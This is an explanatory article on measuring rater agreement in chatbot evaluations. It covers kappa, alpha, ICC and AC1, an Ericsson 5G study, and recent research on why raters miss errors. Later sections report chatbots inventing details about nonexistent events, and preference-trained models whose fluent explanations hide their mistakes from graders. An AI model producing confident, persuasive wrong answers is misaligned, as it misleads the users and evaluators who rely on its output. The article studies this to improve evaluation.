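| Bard, question 2 | 3.8 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Bard, question 3 | 4.2 | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 |
| LLaMA, question 1 | 2.2 | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 |
| LLaMA, question 2 | 3.0 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 3, 5, 5 |

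In the first set, the experts never differ by more than two points. In the second, some experts give the top grade to answers that others give the lowest grade, including GPT-3.5's answer about whether a single modem can steer traffic. Alpha with squared differences is 0.70 for the first set and 0.37 for the second. The one-way ICC for the reliability of the five experts' average is 0.92 for the first set and 0.76 for the second.

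If the real grades were like the first set, the experts broadly agreed about quality, and the low kappa came mostly from small differences. If they were like the second set, the experts probably disagreed about facts, and someone should have checked the disputed answers against the specifications. Ericsson's researchers could have told these cases apart by reporting alpha or an ICC alongside kappa.

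### Matching the statistic to the study

The choice of coefficient depends on how many people rate each item, whether the grades are ordered, whether ratings are missing, and whether the study will use single grades or their average. For a typical chatbot study with a panel of experts and a scale from 1 to 5, alpha measures agreement among the individual grades, and the ICC for the panel's mean measures the reliability of the MOS. Wong and Paritosh point out that majority votes on nominal categories have no equivalent of the Spearman–Brown formula, so researchers have to estimate the reliability of these votes by repeating the ratings or bootstrapping.

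| Study design | Statistic | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters, nominal categories | Cohen's kappa | How often each rater used each category |
| Two raters, ordered grades | Weighted kappa | The weights |
| Several raters, nominal categories, equal number of ratings per item | Fleiss' kappa | The table of counts |
| Two or more raters, ordered grades or missing ratings | Krippendorff's alpha | The distance between grades, and how many ratings are missing |
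| Numerical grades, used one at a time | ICC for a single rater | The form of ICC |
| Numerical grades, averaged into a MOS | ICC for the mean of *k* raters | The form, the number of raters and the single-rater ICC |
| Nearly all ratings in one category | Gwet's AC1, or AC2 for ordered grades | Percent agreement for each category |

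## Reading an agreement figure

Soman and Ranjani call their kappa of 0.316 "fair", a term from a scale that the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Many researchers still use that scale to judge whether their raters agreed well enough, but the same kappa has a less favorable label on other scales. Kappa also depends on what share of the answers were good, so two raters who agree on 80% of answers can have a kappa of 0.60 in one test and below zero in another.

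### Verbal labels and fixed thresholds

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their boundaries were arbitrary but recommended the scale as a guideline for practitioners. There is no calculation behind placing the line between "moderate" and "substantial" at 0.60 instead of 0.55 or 0.65.

Mary McHugh, writing for medical researchers in 2012, proposed stricter labels. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how consistently people classify ultrasound recordings of blood flow, applied both scales to the same results.

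| Kappa | Landis and Koch | McHugh |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.20 | slight | none |
| 0.21 to 0.39 | fair | minimal |
| 0.40 to 0.59 | moderate | weak |
| 0.60 to 0.79 | substantial | moderate |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | almost perfect | strong |
| Above 0.90 | almost perfect | almost perfect |

Landis and Koch put values of exactly 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 in the lower band, and call values of zero or less "poor". The Ericsson experts' agreement is "fair" on one scale and "minimal" on the other. "Moderate" covers almost entirely different values on the two scales, so a reader learns very little from the word without a number.

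Krippendorff advises researchers to rely on ratings with an alpha of at least 0.80, to draw only tentative conclusions from an alpha between 0.667 and 0.80, and to distrust anything lower. *ReasoningFlow* (2026), which sorts the steps of a language model's reasoning into categories, takes an alpha above 0.8 as validation of its scheme. However, four of the paper's authors did the sorting, and outsiders with only the written instructions might agree less.

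Researchers mix these standards. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) had two language models grade records of 60 research tasks done by AI. Alpha for correctness was 0.629, below the 0.67 target the paper mentions for another measure. The paper calls 0.629 "moderate", which fits McHugh's scale, and 0.711 "substantial", which fits Landis and Koch's.

The label "substantial agreement" can also cover a wide range of results. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, tested whether chatbots follow medical guidelines and had 56 clinicians check the test, including its automated grader. Kappa between the grader and the clinicians ranged from 0.62 to 0.84 across tasks, and the researchers describe the whole range as substantial agreement. If half the answers in each task were correct, the grader and the clinicians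 would disagree on 19% of answers at a kappa of 0.62 and 8% at 0.84.

James cites Wong and colleagues (2021), who argue that fixed thresholds for agreement are too rigid for complex or subjective tasks, and that researchers should instead repeat the ratings and use the results as a benchmark. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth marks in children's shed teeth, similarly argues that agreement good enough for psychology may be unacceptable in medicine or forensic work.

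How much agreement is enough depends on how the ratings will be used as much as on the field. Raters who agree only modestly may still produce an average good enough to rank chatbots that differ clearly, but one of those raters alone should not decide whether a chatbot's instructions for wiring a transmitter are safe.

### How lopsided ratings affect kappa

Suppose that two engineers mark 100 answers from a weak chatbot and 100 from a strong one. They agree on 80 answers each time.

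| | Weak chatbot | Strong chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Both engineers mark the answer correct | 40 | 80 |
| Both mark it incorrect | 40 | 0 |
| Only engineer A marks it incorrect | 10 | 10 |
| Only engineer B marks it incorrect | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.11 |

The counts for the weak chatbot are invented. Those for the strong one come from an example in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023). The two engineers grading the strong chatbot each mark 90 answers correct, so their chance agreement is 82%, the same as for the earlier pair. Their actual agreement is slightly lower, so their kappa is negative.

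Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to this effect, which researchers now call the kappa paradox, in a 1990 paper whose title begins "High agreement but low kappa". The low kappa seems unfair to raters who agree on most answers. Kappa also becomes unstable. If each engineer still marks ten of the strong chatbot's answers incorrect, but they now have one of those answers in common, percent agreement rises to 82% and kappa rises by 0.11. An equivalent change for the weak chatbot raises kappa by only 0.04.

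In extreme cases, a single rating decides the result, as it did for the 30 statements in *ragR*. This can also happen in larger tests. In *AVCORP* (2026), a paper on helping language models detect deception, kappa was 0 on one criterion because an automated grader failed one of 200 records that two people had both passed. In *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist*, eight raters checked 20 extracts from medical records, and one checklist item had 97% agreement but a Fleiss' kappa of 0.027.

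### Gwet's alternative and the case against it

The statistician Kilem Gwet blames the paradox on kappa's estimate of chance agreement. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, he considers the formula inadequate and proposes one that can never give more than 0.5. His statistic, AC1, otherwise has the same form as kappa. For two categories, Gwet's estimate of chance agreement is

2 × π × (1 − π),

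where π is the share of "correct" marks, averaged over the two raters.

Vach and Gerke explain the reasoning behind this formula. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some answers and toss a fair coin for the others. Chance agreement can arise only when at least one rater tosses a coin, and the two marks then match half the time, so it equals half the share of answers that involve a coin toss. Nobody can observe that share, so Gwet estimates it as 4 × π × (1 − π), because an even split between the categories may be a sign of random rating.

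For the strong chatbot, the estimated share of coin tosses is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.36, and chance agreement is half of that, 0.18. AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.76. For the weak chatbot, the estimated share is 1 and AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa. A share of 1 is hard to believe, because it means that at least one engineer was guessing on every answer. Two careful engineers would also mark about half the answers correct if the chatbot were right half the time.

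With more than two categories, Gwet calculates π × (1 − π) for each, adds the results and divides by the number of categories minus one. AC2 is the weighted version for ordered grades and, like weighted kappa, gives partial credit for near misses.

AC1 usually stays closer to percent agreement than kappa does. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders. For schizoid personality disorder, four pairs agreed on between 88% and 100% of cases. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and their AC1s were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000. The paper argues that a low coefficient undermines the confidence clinicians need in their measures. AC1 may also vary less from one sample to the next. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) cite simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 was often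 more stable than several versions of kappa.

Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 measures something different from kappa. If two raters mark answers independently and each marks a share π correct, then 2 × π × (1 − π) is the probability that they disagree. AC1 thus compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, which they find counterintuitive. For the same percent agreement, kappa falls and AC1 rises as the marks become more lopsided.

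They also dispute Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Measuring bias requires a true value to compare the estimates with, and Gwet derived his from the coin-tossing model that AC1 is based on. AC1 was therefore likely to come closer to it than kappa was.

We can test both statistics by keeping ten "incorrect" marks per engineer and changing only how many of them fall on the same answers:

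| Answers both mark incorrect | Percent agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 82% | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 | 0.76 |

When the engineers have only one rejected answer in common, they agree no more than if each had picked ten answers at random, yet AC1 is 0.78. When they have none in common, their agreement is the lowest possible for two people who each reject ten answers, and AC1 is still 0.76. In that second case, a company that corrected every answer engineer A rejected would leave in place every answer engineer B rejected. The company could detect this problem from kappa, which is zero in the first case and negative in the second, but not from AC1.

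The negative kappa gives no evidence that the engineers agree about errors, but it does not show that they apply opposite standards either. Two engineers who each picked ten answers out of 100 at random would have none in common about one time in three.

The 80 answers that both engineers accepted also have some value as evidence. Menzner and Leidner compare such cases to an aircraft inspection, where engineers leave most boxes on a list of possible defects unticked, and confirming that a defect is absent can be an important part of the job. A company may likewise want to know how often a second engineer would accept an answer that the first one accepted. But percentages show this directly, without a model of coin tosses.

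The verbal labels make AC1 more misleading. On Landis and Koch's scale, 0.76 would be "substantial" agreement. Vach and Gerke object to using the scale for AC1 because Landis and Koch designed it for kappa, and AC1 is usually higher than kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning. *Mechanical axis image quality of the EOS imaging system*, a study of X-ray images, still presents kappa's thresholds as a guideline for AC1. The study of children's teeth reports both AC1 and a form of kappa because AC1 has no accepted thresholds.

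Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic before seeing the results and reporting at least one other as a check. The first precaution also applies to the weights in weighted kappa.

### Agreement on each category

The simplest protection against both problems is to report agreement separately for correct and incorrect answers, using the calculation that Vanbelle and colleagues describe. The engineers then have these results:

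| | Weak chatbot | Strong chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on "correct" | 80% | 89% |
| Agreement on "incorrect" | 80% | 0% |

These figures show that the engineers largely agree on which of the strong chatbot's answers to accept, but have not agreed on any error. Neither 80% nor −0.11 makes this clear.

Agreement by category does not allow for chance, so readers also need to know how often the raters used each category. When both raters use a category equally often, the link with kappa is simple:

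κ = (agreement on the category − share of marks in the category) / (1 − share of marks in the category).

For the strong chatbot, this gives (0 − 0.10) / 0.90 for "incorrect" and (0.889 − 0.90) / 0.10 for "correct", which both equal −0.11. The 89% agreement on correct answers is slightly below the 90% expected from two people who each accepted 90% of the answers at random.

Some medical studies already report these figures. *Intra and interobserver reliability of the interpretation of high-resolution computed tomography*, a study of lung scans from premature infants, gives separate indices for positive and negative decisions alongside kappa. When graders mark chatbot answers correct or incorrect, the four counts in the engineers' table take little more space than a coefficient, and readers can calculate every statistic from them. For a scale from 1 to 5, researchers can publish the same kind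 of table with five rows and five columns.

### Three cases from 2026

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 runs in which language models carried out scientific tasks. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the reasoning steps in a sample of runs, for example as a hypothesis or a test, and mark the links between steps. Three experts then reviewed the labels and links for 25 runs. The experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, and their average kappa was 0.067.

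The paper attributes the low kappa to the large majority of "correct" marks. It prefers the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which was 0.853, and calls the agreement substantial. For two categories, PABAK is twice the percent agreement minus one, so it adds no information to the 92.6%. It is kappa with chance agreement set at 50%, the rate for two fair coins, and it would be 0.60 for both of the engineers' tests.

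Judging by the paper's other figures, one expert rejected about 95 of the 976 labels and links he or she reviewed, another rejected about 5 of 975, and the two never rejected the same one. Claude's error rate was therefore almost 10% by the first expert's marks and about 0.5% by the second's. All three experts accepted most of the labels, which gives the method some support. But the error rate remains uncertain by a factor of nearly twenty, and the study relies on labels of this kind for its main findings, such as that the models ignored evidence in 68% of runs.

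In the second case, the disagreements were much less serious. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to summarise the legal issues in Italian tax-court judgments. Two experts with doctorates in tax law both graded 28 of the summaries from 1 to 5. For form, which covers readability, grammar and legal terminology, they gave the same grade 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Weighted kappa was −0.11 and AC2 was 0.98.

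The two experts' averages, 4.86 and 4.93, imply that one gave four summaries a 4, the other gave two summaries a 4, and all their other grades were 5s. They disagreed on six summaries, so they never gave a 4 to the same one. As with the strong chatbot, this is the least agreement possible with those grades. With the most agreement possible, both of the second expert's 4s would have matched the first expert's. Kappa would then have been 0.63, but AC2 would have risen only from 0.98 to 0.99, because it gives a 4 against a 5 about 94% of full credit.

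Piccioli and colleagues regard AC2 as the more faithful measure here, and they are right for readers deciding whether to use the system. Both experts thought that every summary was well written, and a dispute over a 4 or a 5 hardly matters to that decision. But the grades do not show whether the experts would recognise the same badly written summary, because neither thought there was one. Piccioli and colleagues also report lower agreement on whether the model had stated an issue at the right level of generality. The experts gave the same grade only 64.3% of the time, and kappa with quadratic weights was 0.48, but AC2 was still 0.93.

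The third case depends on what "consensus" means. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared language models with medical experts who assessed 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. Three experts answered each multiple-choice question about each paper. The study reports consensus in 310 of 336 cases (92.26%) and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34.

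Consensus here meant that at least two of the three experts chose the same option. This always happens when a question has only two options. With four equally likely options, three people answering at random would reach consensus 62.5% of the time. When only two of the three experts agree, just one of the three possible pairs matches, so the share of matching pairs could have been from 31% to 92%, depending on how many of the 310 cases were unanimous.

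The researchers set alpha aside because one different answer among three had a large effect on it and, in their view, hid the broader pattern. They calculated the share of matching pairs for each question and counted how often all three experts agreed, only two did, or none did. These counts are more informative than a single consensus figure. But one expert's dissent is still a real disagreement, and the share of matching pairs does not correct for agreement by chance.

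### Confidence intervals for kappa

A kappa calculated from a sample of answers would change somewhat with a different sample. For two raters, an approximate standard error is

SE = √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / n] / (1 − chance agreement),

where *n* is the number of answers, and the 95% confidence interval is κ ± 1.96 × SE.

For the weak chatbot, the square root is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 0.04. Dividing by 0.5 gives a standard error of 0.08, so the interval is 0.60 ± 0.16, or 0.44 to 0.76. On Landis and Koch's scale, the engineers' agreement could be moderate or substantial. With 16 answers in roughly the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.21 to 0.99, or from "fair" to "almost perfect". An interval as narrow as a single band would require about 250 answers.

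James recommends intervals over significance tests, because a test shows only whether agreement is better than chance. With 1,000 answers, half of them correct, a kappa of 0.20 would be clearly above zero but still count as "slight". Intervals also help readers judge whether agreement really differs between two tasks or two groups of raters.

The formula works poorly when ratings are lopsided. For the strong chatbot it gives an interval of −0.55 to 0.32, although kappa can't fall below −0.11 when each engineer rejects ten of 100 answers. *AVCORP* instead used bootstrapping, with 2,000 new samples drawn from the rated items. Bootstrapping would also mislead here, because the engineers never rejected the same answer. No new sample could contain an answer that both rejected, so kappa could never come out above zero, and the interval would wrongly seem to rule out any agreement about errors.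 Rating more answers would help, particularly more incorrect ones.

For a panel of several raters, a similar approximation uses the agreement on each item. If *s* is the standard deviation of those agreements across *n* items,

SE = s / [√n × (1 − chance agreement)].

The two invented sets of grades that match the Ericsson study's published results give similar intervals around 0.316. With the multiplier *t* = 2.13 for sixteen items, the interval is 0.13 to 0.50 for the set with small disagreements and 0.15 to 0.48 for the set with large ones. The agreement that Soman and Ranjani call fair could therefore be anywhere from slight to moderate. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the sixteen answers as independent even though the answers respond to only four questions.

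## What raters miss when they judge technical correctness

The Ericsson experts' kappa of 0.316 shows that they often gave different grades, but it doesn't explain why. Raters can disagree about a technical answer for at least five reasons:

- They know different things, so one recognises a mistake that another takes for a fact.
- They weigh correctness against completeness differently.
- Some are more severe than others.
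- The question has no single accepted answer.
- Some check the claims, while others go by how the answer reads.

An agreement statistic combines raters' severity, gaps in knowledge and failure to check answers into one number, although their consequences are very different. A severe rater who grades every chatbot lowers all the scores equally, but a rater who doesn't check may give full marks to instructions that would damage a router. Gaps in knowledge and failure to check can also produce agreement, because five raters who skip the same check will all miss the same mistake.

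### What the Ericsson experts were grading

Soman and Ranjani describe what each chatbot wrote, and their descriptions show where the experts had room to disagree. The first question asked for the layers of the 5G spectrum:

| Chatbot | Frequency limits | Pros and cons of each band | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Below 1 GHz, 1 to 6 GHz, above 6 GHz | Yes | 4.4 |
| Bard | None | Yes | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | None | No | 2.8 |
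| LLaMA | Below 600 MHz, 600 MHz to 24 GHz, above 24 GHz | No | 2.2 |

The two sets of limits conflict, since a 10 GHz signal is in the high band in GPT-4's answer but the middle band in LLaMA's. Soman and Ranjani note that sources describe the bands differently, so an expert used to one convention could mark the other wrong while a colleague accepts both. Bard named the bands low, mid and high without giving frequencies, so the experts had no figures to dispute. Its answer scored almost as well as GPT-4's.

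The scores follow the pros and cons more closely than the frequencies. Soman and Ranjani think that a customer without technical knowledge would find the pros and cons useful, but that accurate frequencies are equally important. Experts who think mainly of the customer will mark Bard down less for leaving out the figures than experts who think mainly of precision.

The second question, about 5G architectures, could be read in different ways. GPT-4 named standalone 5G and non-standalone 5G, which relies on existing network infrastructure, and all five experts gave it a 5. GPT-3.5 listed centralised, distributed and cloud versions of the radio access network, the part of the system that connects phones to the operator, and scored 2.6. Some experts may have thought this was wrong, and others that it answered a different question from the one intended. Bard gave the same two architectures as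 GPT-4 but added network slicing and edge computing, and scored 3.8. Whether that addition is a mistake or a useful extra depends on how strictly "architecture" is defined.

The third question, on the uses of mid-band 5G, has no complete answer. Bard's list included mobile broadband, fixed wireless access (internet service for a building over the mobile network), virtual reality and automation. GPT-3.5's answer included video streaming, gaming and connected devices. LLaMA's answer described the uses as subjective, explained the advantages of mid-band, and gave a few brief examples such as connected cars. Soman and Ranjani also call the applications subjective, and think users need to know why mid-band suits those applications. LLaMA's answer put those reasons first, yet it scored 2.2, the lowest of the four. GPT-4's answer gave a long list and the reasons, and scored 4.8.

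### The same score for a right and a wrong explanation

The fourth question was whether a single modem can steer traffic between LTE data connections or between 5G network slices. According to Soman and Ranjani, all four chatbots correctly said that it can, but only GPT-4 gave the right justification. The other three confused steering with being connected to two networks at once.

| Chatbot | Conclusion | Justification, according to the authors | MOS |
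|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Correct | Correct | 4.2 |
| Bard | Correct | Incorrect | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Correct | Incorrect | 3.4 |
| LLaMA | Correct | Incorrect | 2.2 |

Bard may have tied with GPT-4 because the experts missed the mistake. Or they may have noticed it but thought it hardly mattered, since the customer had asked a yes-or-no question and got the right reply. Some experts may also have taken off a point for the mistake and given it back for completeness, because Bard's answer described the benefits of network slicing at length.

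The experts may also have disagreed. A mean of 4.2 can come from four 4s and a 5, or from four 5s and a 1. In the second case, one expert thought Bard's answer was very poor and the other four found no fault in it. GPT-4 may have lost points for something unrelated, such as leaving out a detail.

Finally, Soman and Ranjani could be wrong about Bard. Their verdict is also a human judgment, and they knew which chatbot had written each answer.

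The three faulty answers all contain the same kind of confusion, but their scores range from 2.2 to 4.2, so something other than the presence of that mistake must have influenced the grades. The experts may have penalised GPT-3.5's answer for being short. They may also have thought the confusion was more serious in one answer than in another.

Readers can't distinguish between these explanations using the published means of a combined grade. The individual grades would show whether the experts were split, but not why an expert gave Bard a 4, since the expert could have either overlooked the mistake or forgiven it.

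### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

If raters judge an answer by how it reads, changing its tone should affect how many errors they find. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early experiment on this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*.

The researchers first tested how much errors matter to an overall grade. Crowdworkers looked for ten kinds of error in 900 texts, which included news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were human-written references. A separate group graded the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the grade most. Factual errors and misrepresenting the request also lowered it, but by much less. A single quality grade can therefore fail to reflect factual errors that other raters have found.

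Hosking and colleagues also included some texts that a model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in these texts, although being off-topic doesn't make a text's facts less true. A poor general impression seems to have affected their judgment of accuracy, even though they had instructions to judge each kind of error separately.

In the main experiment, five language models produced 1,500 texts. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words, or to use complex and technical ones. A fifth set had no such instruction. One group of crowdworkers graded overall quality, a second looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each text was.

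The instructions might have changed the number of real errors as well as the tone. The authors therefore checked 300 texts themselves for each kind of error and used their own marks as an estimate of the truth. Leaving out texts in which the model refused to answer, the two groups found factual errors in these shares of the texts:

| Style | Crowdworkers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
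| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple words | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex words | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the authors in every style, by about 5 percentage points for cautious texts and 22 for assertive ones. Among the cautious, uninstructed and assertive texts, the crowdworkers rated the assertive ones most accurate and the cautious ones least, the reverse of the authors' ranking. Hosking and colleagues suggest that cautious texts had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

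The crowdworkers were also worse at noticing when a text misrepresented the request if the text was assertive. They reported this error in 2.6% of assertive texts, while the authors found it in 19.3%. For cautious texts, the figures were 8.5% and 14.6%. Raters need no outside knowledge to spot this error, because the request is on their screen.

Much of the gap probably exists because raters checked too little. The researchers instructed them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the pay was £0.60 for each pair of texts, and median earnings were above £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read a request and two responses, and check both responses for seven kinds of error.

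The authors' figures are less precise than the table suggests. The percentages correspond to about 6 errors in 48 cautious texts and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the difference between the two rates could be due to chance. The growth of the gap between crowdworkers and authors is harder to explain by chance, though it also rests on these small samples. The authors concede that their marks aren't strictly unbiased, since they knew what the experiment was about.

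Ratings of quality correlated with ratings of assertiveness at 0.68 and with ratings of complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues point out that the direction of cause is unclear, because raters may reward an assertive tone or may think that a good answer sounds assertive. Texts generated with the cautious instruction got the lowest quality grades, but that instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and raters dislike refusals.

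Hosking and colleagues also cite Kabir and colleagues (2023), who studied answers to programming questions. People preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference partly to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style.

### Long answers, explanations and labels

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) studied raters who were more careful than crowdworkers in a hurry, who might be unusually easy to impress. The team, at the University of Aveiro in Portugal, had four doctoral candidates and two professors in communication technology. Three of them evaluated answers from four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Two others graded the same answers and then analysed the evaluators' grades and comments.

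The study had three rounds, with ten, seven and six questions. In the first two, the evaluators graded each answer from 1 to 5 on many criteria. In the third, they only reported errors, and the questions were trick questions about things that don't exist. One was about changes in a UNESCO charter on AI education. Another was about a summit on AI and democracy in Brussels, which Gemini described in detail, listing its results.

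The evaluators tended to reward length and long lists of sources, even when the sources were irrelevant or the links didn't work. Gemini used 1,551 words to answer a question about bus passengers' rights, four times as many as the shortest answer, but was not correspondingly more informative. Some evaluators also treated "correctness" as a question about depth or bias, so a low grade could mean that the answer was true but brief. In one case, three evaluators gave the same travel plan the lowest, middle and highest grades for relevance. The evaluator who gave the lowest grade objected that the plan had no train timetable. The one who gave it a 3 made the same objection and added that the costs were missing.

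Oliveira and colleagues emphasize Gemini's answer about the UNESCO charter. Gemini correctly answered that the charter didn't exist, but then listed changes based on other UNESCO documents. None of the three evaluators reported a problem. Oliveira and colleagues see this as a failure to notice speculation, although an evaluator could reasonably have found the related documents helpful after the correction. LeChat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, made a clearer mistake on the same question by stating that UNESCO had adopted the charter in May 2025.

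The study gives detailed examples but not the share of errors that the evaluators missed. With only three evaluators, it also can't show how common these habits are. The evaluators belonged to the research team and knew the purpose of the experiment, which should have made them more alert than ordinary users.

A chatbot's explanation could make checking easier by giving the rater steps to follow, but it could also make a wrong answer more persuasive. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested this with 19 undergraduates who had passed a placement test in mathematics and English. The researchers chose 40 problems at roughly the level of American school mathematics competitions, each with a model's answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without the model's working and eight others with it.

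The students were right in 127 of 152 judgments (83.6%) without the working and 123 of 152 (80.9%) with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The working therefore gave no measurable help to students who could already judge most of the answers themselves, but it helped weaker raters considerably. Three language models that judged the same answers without time to reason were right 55.0% of the time from the answer alone and 84.8% when they saw the working.

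Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters for their larger experiments, after finding moderate agreement between the models and the students. One experiment followed a model called Tulu through its training, including a late stage that taught it to produce the kind of answer people prefer. The researchers looked at school arithmetic problems where the raters had accepted a wrong answer before seeing any working. Before the preference training, seeing the working led raters to reject 71.7% of these answers, compared with 60.2% afterwards. The researchers think more fluent explanations removed clues to the errors.

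They also found that raters caught fewer of the wrong answers from stronger models. This may be partly due to the problems rather than the explanations, because a strong model makes most of its mistakes on problems that are hard for raters too. Both results need confirmation with human raters, but they suggest that grading could become less reliable as chatbots improve. Raters also have less reason to keep looking for mistakes when they find only one in fifty answers.

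Raters' beliefs about the author can also matter. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (*Label Over Logic?*, 2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the claim that something must be right because people have always done it. Each participant saw either one of four labels on all the comments or no label. People had written all the comments with help from AI, regardless of the label.

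| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| Written by AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Written by a human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

The labels mainly affected ratings of comments that contained a fallacy. The AI label changed little compared with no label, so participants seem to have relaxed their standards for human authors rather than become stricter with AI. Those who saw a label naming a human as the main author finished about three minutes sooner, which may mean they read less critically.

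These participants judged everyday arguments, not technical claims, and experts might rely less on labels. If the effect carries over to technical answers, it matters most when raters compare chatbots with human specialists and know which is which. It wouldn't explain differences between the four Ericsson chatbots, since all of those answers came from AI.

### Raters who agree on the wrong answer

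Experienced specialists grading in their own field should miss fewer errors than crowdworkers or students, but they don't always know the answer, and they can share misconceptions with other practitioners. An engineering test from IBM and its academic partners gives an idea of how often this can happen, although its participants answered questions themselves instead of grading a chatbot's answers.

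*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 118 rules that engineers wrote for maintaining equipment such as air-conditioning units, chillers and pumps. Each question lists sensor readings and asks for the most likely cause, such as a broken belt or a wrong command from the control system. Nine engineering practitioners answered 40 four-option questions without outside help.

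The nine practitioners answered 45.0% of the 40 questions correctly on average, with individual scores ranging from 25.0% to 67.5%. Four of them had worked directly with air-handling units or chillers, the most common equipment in the test. Those four averaged 41.9%, slightly less than the whole group. All nine practitioners were wrong on twelve questions. If they had guessed at random, they would likely have all been wrong on only about three.

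The practitioners' Fleiss' kappa was 0.40, higher than that of the Ericsson experts. Two practitioners chose the same option 55.4% of the time on average. Since practitioners were right only 45.0% of the time, two of them must have chosen the same wrong option in at least a tenth of all comparisons. A researcher without the answer key would have counted those matches as evidence of reliability.

The answer key could be wrong on some questions, or two causes could be equally plausible. But on eight of the twelve questions that every practitioner got wrong, more than half of the language models chose the official answer, which makes a faulty key less likely for those eight. The engineers who wrote the rules had 10 to 15 years of experience and professional certificates, and they had labelled all twelve questions as entry-level. The practitioners had less specialised experience, so the test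 doesn't show how often certified specialists share a mistake.

De Silva and colleagues also asked five experts to rate a language model's explanations for 27 questions. The experts agreed on a favourable verdict in 85% of paired ratings, but weighted kappa was only 0.22 to 0.28. Agreement was lowest for a type of heat exchanger that requires detailed operating knowledge, perhaps because the experts knew different things about it.

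Raters can also agree because their group has made up its own rules. Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023), in *Common Law Annotations*, divided twelve researchers into six pairs and asked every pair to grade replies in everyday conversations on how appropriate, informative and human-sounding they were. Each criterion had a one-sentence definition and a scale from 1 to 5. The partners in each pair graded sets of 50 replies separately, met for half an hour to settle their differences, and then wrote guidelines for other raters. The title refers to common law, in which courts in different countries build up different rules from their own past decisions.

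Two of the rater pairs had to regrade the same replies until their average weighted kappa passed 0.7. Both succeeded, but raters agreed less across pairs than within them. To grade "information", the first pair had decided to look at how specific a reply was, while the second had looked at its length and whether its facts were correct. Each pair graded consistently, but they measured different things under the same name.

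The remaining four pairs moved on to new replies after each discussion, and none reached 0.7. Two of these pairs, Groups 3 and 6, gave a low grade for information to any reply that added nothing new, while Groups 4 and 5 gave such a reply at least a 3 if it was relevant. In one round, a researcher from Group 5 had a kappa of 0.39 with a member of Group 4, but between 0.01 and 0.09 with the four members of Groups 3 and 6.

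Which chatbot scored higher could depend on the guidelines. Under Group 4's rules, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, averaged 4.31 for information, and a version of Meta's BlenderBot averaged 3.85. Under Group 6's rules, GPT-3 averaged 2.56 and BlenderBot 3.38. A reader who saw only one group's results could not know that another reasonable definition reversed the ranking.

Crowdworkers who followed the written guidelines showed the same pattern more weakly. For the last four groups, their average kappa for information was 0.31 when they used the same guidelines and 0.22 when they used different ones. For appropriateness, it was 0.42 and 0.38. The researchers had also agreed fairly well on appropriateness across groups that had never spoken. People seem to share an idea of what makes a reply appropriate, but not of what counts as information.

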